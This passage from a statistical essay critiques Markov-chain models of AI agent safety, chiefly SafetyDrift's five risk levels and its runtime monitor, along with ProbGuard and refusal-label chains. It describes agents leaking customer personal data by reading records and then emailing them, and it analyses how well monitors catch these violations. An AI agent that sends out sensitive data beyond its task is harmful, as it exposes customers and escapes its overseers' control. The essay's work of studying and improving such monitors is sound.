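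With 100 samples per mode, even perfect test results would guarantee little about a long conversation. If all 100 answers in a mode are safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on average safety per turn is about 0.97. The bound for the whole conversation falls to 0.74 over ten turns and 0.55 over twenty. Certifying 99% safety over ten turns requires a per-turn bound of about 0.999, which takes roughly 3,000 safe answers in a row for every mode. Those answers would also have to come from the worst state and the worst message in each mode, which random sampling is unlikely to find.

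## Predicting violations by agents from a few risk levels

Grouping conversations into four modes, as in the turn-by-turn bounds, is a form of lumping. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) takes lumping much further. It describes the behaviour of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as file systems and email, with a Markov chain of only five states. The chain is small enough to check by hand, so the effects of merging states are easy to see.

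This harm builds up over several actions. An agent asked to summarise customer feedback may read customer records, save them to a working file and email the result to the team. Each action looks reasonable by itself, but together they leak data if the email contains personal details.

### From 60 states to five levels

After each step, the state records three features:

- the most sensitive data the agent has seen, on a five-point scale from none to credentials such as passwords;
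- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading only, through writing files and running code, to using the network;
- whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible.

Twelve rules assign the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The level is mild if the agent has read sensitive data, elevated if it has read credentials, and critical if it has both read sensitive data and used the network. If the action is also irreversible, such as sending an email, the level is violated.

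Dhodapkar and Pishori make "violated" an absorbing state because nobody can unsend an email. The three features alone don't guarantee that a run stays in that state. The first two keep their highest value so far, but in the printed formula the third describes only the latest action. An agent that emailed sensitive data and then read a file would therefore drop from "violated" to "critical". The published transition matrix contains no downward moves, so the program presumably keeps the worst level a run has reached.

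### When merged states still form a Markov chain

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's theorem on when the states of a Markov chain can be lumped into groups. For any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B at the next step. These shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the lumped chain. If the condition fails, then for some starting distributions the groups don't form a Markov chain, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes.

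Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. A sunny day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After rain, the chances of sun, rain and snow are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and after snow they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Rain and snow can merge into "bad weather", because both lead to sun with probability 1/4 and to more bad weather with probability 3/4. Sun and rain can't merge, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4.

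The mild level in *SafetyDrift* fails this condition under almost any realistic behaviour. An agent that has read sensitive data without using any other tool is at mild, and a single email takes it to violated. An agent that has emailed someone about ordinary internal documents is also at mild, but another such email leaves it there. To reach violated, it would first have to read sensitive data, which would take it to critical.

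Merging different kinds of tasks causes a larger problem. Suppose we count how many steps lead directly to a violation for two kinds of agents.

| Current level | Communication tasks | Debugging tasks | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 240 of 800 steps (30%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 242 of 1,000 (24.2%) |
| Critical | 40 of 100 steps (40%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |

In both communication and debugging tasks, a violation is more likely at the critical level than at mild. In the pooled data, a violation looks four times as likely at mild as at critical, because most steps at mild come from communication tasks and most steps at critical come from debugging. Risk in the pooled data also depends on the agent's earlier steps, not just its current level. An agent that has spent ten steps at critical without a violation is almost certainly debugging, so its risk at the next step is close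 to 2% rather than the pooled rate of 5.8%.

### The inversion in the measured risks

Dhodapkar and Pishori designed 40 tasks, ten of each of four types. An agent based on Claude Sonnet attempted each task 5 to 10 times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. They fitted one chain to all task types together and a separate chain to each type.

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated risk within five steps |
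|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | below 5% from any level |
| Debugging | 67 | 3% | below 5% from any level |

In the pooled chain, an agent at mild has a 46.3% risk of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at critical. This is because an agent moves straight to violated with probability 0.13 per step from mild and 0.07 from critical. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this difference to the mix of tasks. Steps at mild come disproportionately from communication runs, all of which ended in a violation, while steps at critical come from all four task types. They report that within each type, higher levels carry higher risks.

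The way the chain counts steps probably adds to the inversion. An agent fixing a server can reach critical by running code after seeing a password, then stay there harmlessly until it finishes. Each of those harmless steps lowers the estimated hazard at critical, while a communication run that soon ends in a violation contributes only a few steps there.

No task type has a five-step risk near the pooled figure of 46%. For an agent at the mild risk level, the pooled figure is about half the risk in a communication task and at least nine times the risk in debugging. The low figures for technical tasks are uncertain because they rest on only six violations. For debugging, two violations in 67 runs give a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%.

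Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if its five-step risk exceeds 85%. Elevated qualifies in communication tasks, and mild just qualifies at 85.1%. The name is misleading, because a block on outgoing email would still prevent the violation. Whether a level qualifies also depends on the number of steps counted. Even in the pooled chain, the risk from critical would exceed 85% after 27 steps, since 1 − 0.93^27 is about 0.86.

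Tasks of the same type may also differ in risk. The 80% rate in data handling could mean that every task has an 80% risk, or that eight of the ten tasks always end in a violation and two never do. If every task had the same risk and its runs were independent, we'd expect only about one task in ten to produce a violation in ten runs out of ten. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing chains to agent runs, recommends such a check for hidden differences between repeated runs.

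### Testing whether the past still matters

In a first-order chain, the next level depends only on the current one. One can test this by grouping all the steps at mild by the previous level and comparing the levels that followed. If agents that arrived from safe behave differently from agents that were already at mild, the first-order model is wrong. *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) derives chi-squared tests for this comparison and for whether the transition probabilities stay constant over time.

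The chi-squared test in *SafetyDrift* rejected the first-order model with p below 0.001. The first-order chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. A second-order chain, which also uses the previous level, was correct 81.6% of the time, and a third-order chain 83.6%. The third-order chain's error rate was a third lower than the first-order chain's, at 16.4% compared with 24.7%, but Dhodapkar and Pishori consider the improvement modest and keep the first-order chain because it is simple and fast.

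Next-level accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the chain predicts violations. At every level of the pooled chain, the most likely next level is the current one, with probabilities from 0.54 at safe to 0.93 at critical. The first-order model therefore always predicts no change and never predicts a violation. Its 75.3% accuracy is roughly the share of steps at which the level stayed the same. Coarser levels change less often, which can raise this score and may explain why accuracy rose by seven percentage points when Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from the state.

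A model with longer memory can predict better even if the agents themselves have no memory. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) explains that a lumped chain is generally a hidden Markov process, in which we see the labels but not the true state. Each earlier label then gives more information about the hidden state, such as the type of task. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) gives the condition under which the last k labels are enough: they must determine the probabilities of the next label whatever the hidden state was at the start of those k steps. Repeating the order test within each task type would show how much of the apparent memory comes from mixing tasks.

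A first-order chain can also predict how long runs take even when the next state depends on more than the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs from a second-order process and fitted a first-order chain to each. A test that compared only the times to success accepted all 15 fits, but a comparison of first- and second-order models rejected all 15. If a chain fails either test, the paper advises splitting the data or redefining the states before using it.

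### The missing finished state

According to Dhodapkar and Pishori, "every agent that begins executing will eventually violate safety" if it runs indefinitely without supervision. In their data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

In the fitted chain, an agent that runs forever eventually reaches the violated state with probability 1, because every level has some path to that state and there is no other absorbing state. The same reasoning applies to endless text generation. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead derive the result from the fact that risk levels never fall, but that fact alone would allow an agent to stay at mild forever. They acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, so they concentrate on finite horizons.

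Adding an absorbing state for "finished without a violation" changes the predicted chance of a violation. Of the 285 runs in the training data, 137 ended safely. The runs took roughly 2,200 steps in total, excluding steps after a violation, so the chance of finishing safely was about 6% per step. If we apply that chance at every level and shrink the other probabilities in proportion, the standard matrix formula gives an agent that starts at safe a 51% chance of ever reaching violated. This is close to the 52% of runs that had a violation, but it isn't an independent test, because the finishing rate came from the same runs.

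The correction matters most for technical tasks such as debugging, where the eventual risk would be about 3% instead of 100%. It would change little for communication tasks, because none of the 100 runs ended safely. The risk within a fixed number of steps also falls somewhat, because some agents finish before then. With a 6% chance of finishing at each step, the five-step risk from the critical level drops from 30% to about 26%.

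*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes the missing exit by giving each state one probability of ending in success and another of ending in failure. A safety model can't treat success as the safe outcome, because an agent can complete its task and still commit a violation, for example by emailing a requested summary that contains customers' personal details.

### Warnings on 72 test runs

The runtime monitor looks up the estimated risk for the current level and task type, and warns if that risk exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. It warned in time in 36 of those 38 runs (94.7%, 95% interval 83% to 99%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%, 95% interval 5% to 27%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2%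 of safe runs.

The task type alone may explain the monitor's scores. The test set was chosen to have about the same mix of task types and violations as the whole collection, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging every run of these two types before the agent acts would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, exactly matching the monitor's results.

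The fitted risks also show that the task type largely decides whether a warning appears. Dhodapkar and Pishori find that thresholds around 0.4 to 0.5 work well, and the five-step risk is above 0.5 at every level in data handling and below 0.05 at every level in technical tasks. This would also explain why a second-order version of the monitor had identical scores. Using the task type is legitimate and useful, but the baselines, as described, didn't use it. A better test of the chain would be whether it can tell the 16 data-handling runs with violations from the four without.

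The monitor and the test labels also depend on the same rules. Fixed rules assigned the state at 85% of steps, and Claude Haiku, a smaller model, assigned the rest. The rules detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent that removed every personal detail would still count as committing a violation. The 100% rate for communication tasks may therefore be too high, and a judge that correctly recognised a harmless email would be scored as wrong.

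The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat the 72 test runs as independent when the runs come from at most 40 tasks. Because the split was by run, most test runs are probably new attempts at tasks already used to fit the chain, so the results don't show how well it would predict violations in new tasks.

Acting on a monitor's warnings can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, which tests on recorded runs don't measure. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor and lets it stop a household agent in simulation. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When the monitor stopped any run whose estimated chance of staying safe was below 0.9, 2.6% were unsafe and 10.4% completed the task. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, 14.1% were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

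Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove how many runs it takes to estimate the chain's probabilities accurately, although their experiments used far fewer. They point out that this guarantee doesn't cover errors from states that are too coarse, which more runs would not correct.

### Refusing, hedging and complying

Labels for text have the same problem. Suppose a judge labels each sentence of an answer "refusing", "hedging" or "complying". The "hedging" label would cover both a hedge that leads into a refusal and a disclaimer before dangerous instructions. Compliance might follow the first 5% of the time and the second 80% of the time. If the two are equally common, the lumped chain gives a 42.5% chance of compliance after hedging, which is wrong for both.

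Splitting the label by the type of request or by the preceding sentence would help. Atay and colleagues give a similar example in which people in two communities copy each other's opinions. The pair of numbers who hold an opinion in each community is a Markov chain, but their total is not. But every split leaves fewer observations per group, and for rare harm there may be almost none.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fits a chain with two labels, refusal present and refusal absent, to successive turns of a conversation. On two sets of requests, a turn without a refusal was followed by another 67% and 70% of the time, averaged over open models. Refusals were generally more likely after a refusal than after a turn without one. A first-order Markov chain allows the next label to depend on the current one and excludes only further dependence on earlier labels, although the paper equates the Markov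 property with the absence of such carryover. Some of the carryover could also come from differences between conversations, for example if some contained more dangerous requests throughout.

A lumped chain is most reliable for averages. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) pools all its conversations to model whether two language models agree, and describes the result as an average tendency across conversations. If researchers estimate separate transition probabilities at each step, the chain exactly reproduces the share of texts under each label in the data they used, even when the lumping condition fails, but they could have counted those shares directly. A chain is useful for predicting what will happen to a text from its current label, or beyond the lengths already observed, and both uses depend on the lumping condition.

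Singer and Spilerman, in *Extensions of Markov Models of Social Mobility to Heterogeneous Populations*, describe a check from research on job changes that compares the nth power of the one-step matrix with the changes observed after n steps. The chains often predicted too few people in their original state, because they treated people who rarely move and people who move often as one population. For text, one could take all answers currently labelled "refusing" and check whether the share with that label five sentences later matches the chain's prediction. Unlike the agent levels, text labels can move back towards safety, so the comparison should cover every pair of labels, including "ended".

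Judge errors can make this check fail even if "refusing", "hedging" and "complying" do form a Markov chain. If the judge sometimes confuses these states, the next recorded label will depend on earlier labels as well as the current one. A failed test is therefore a reason to collect a sample of human labels before redefining the states.
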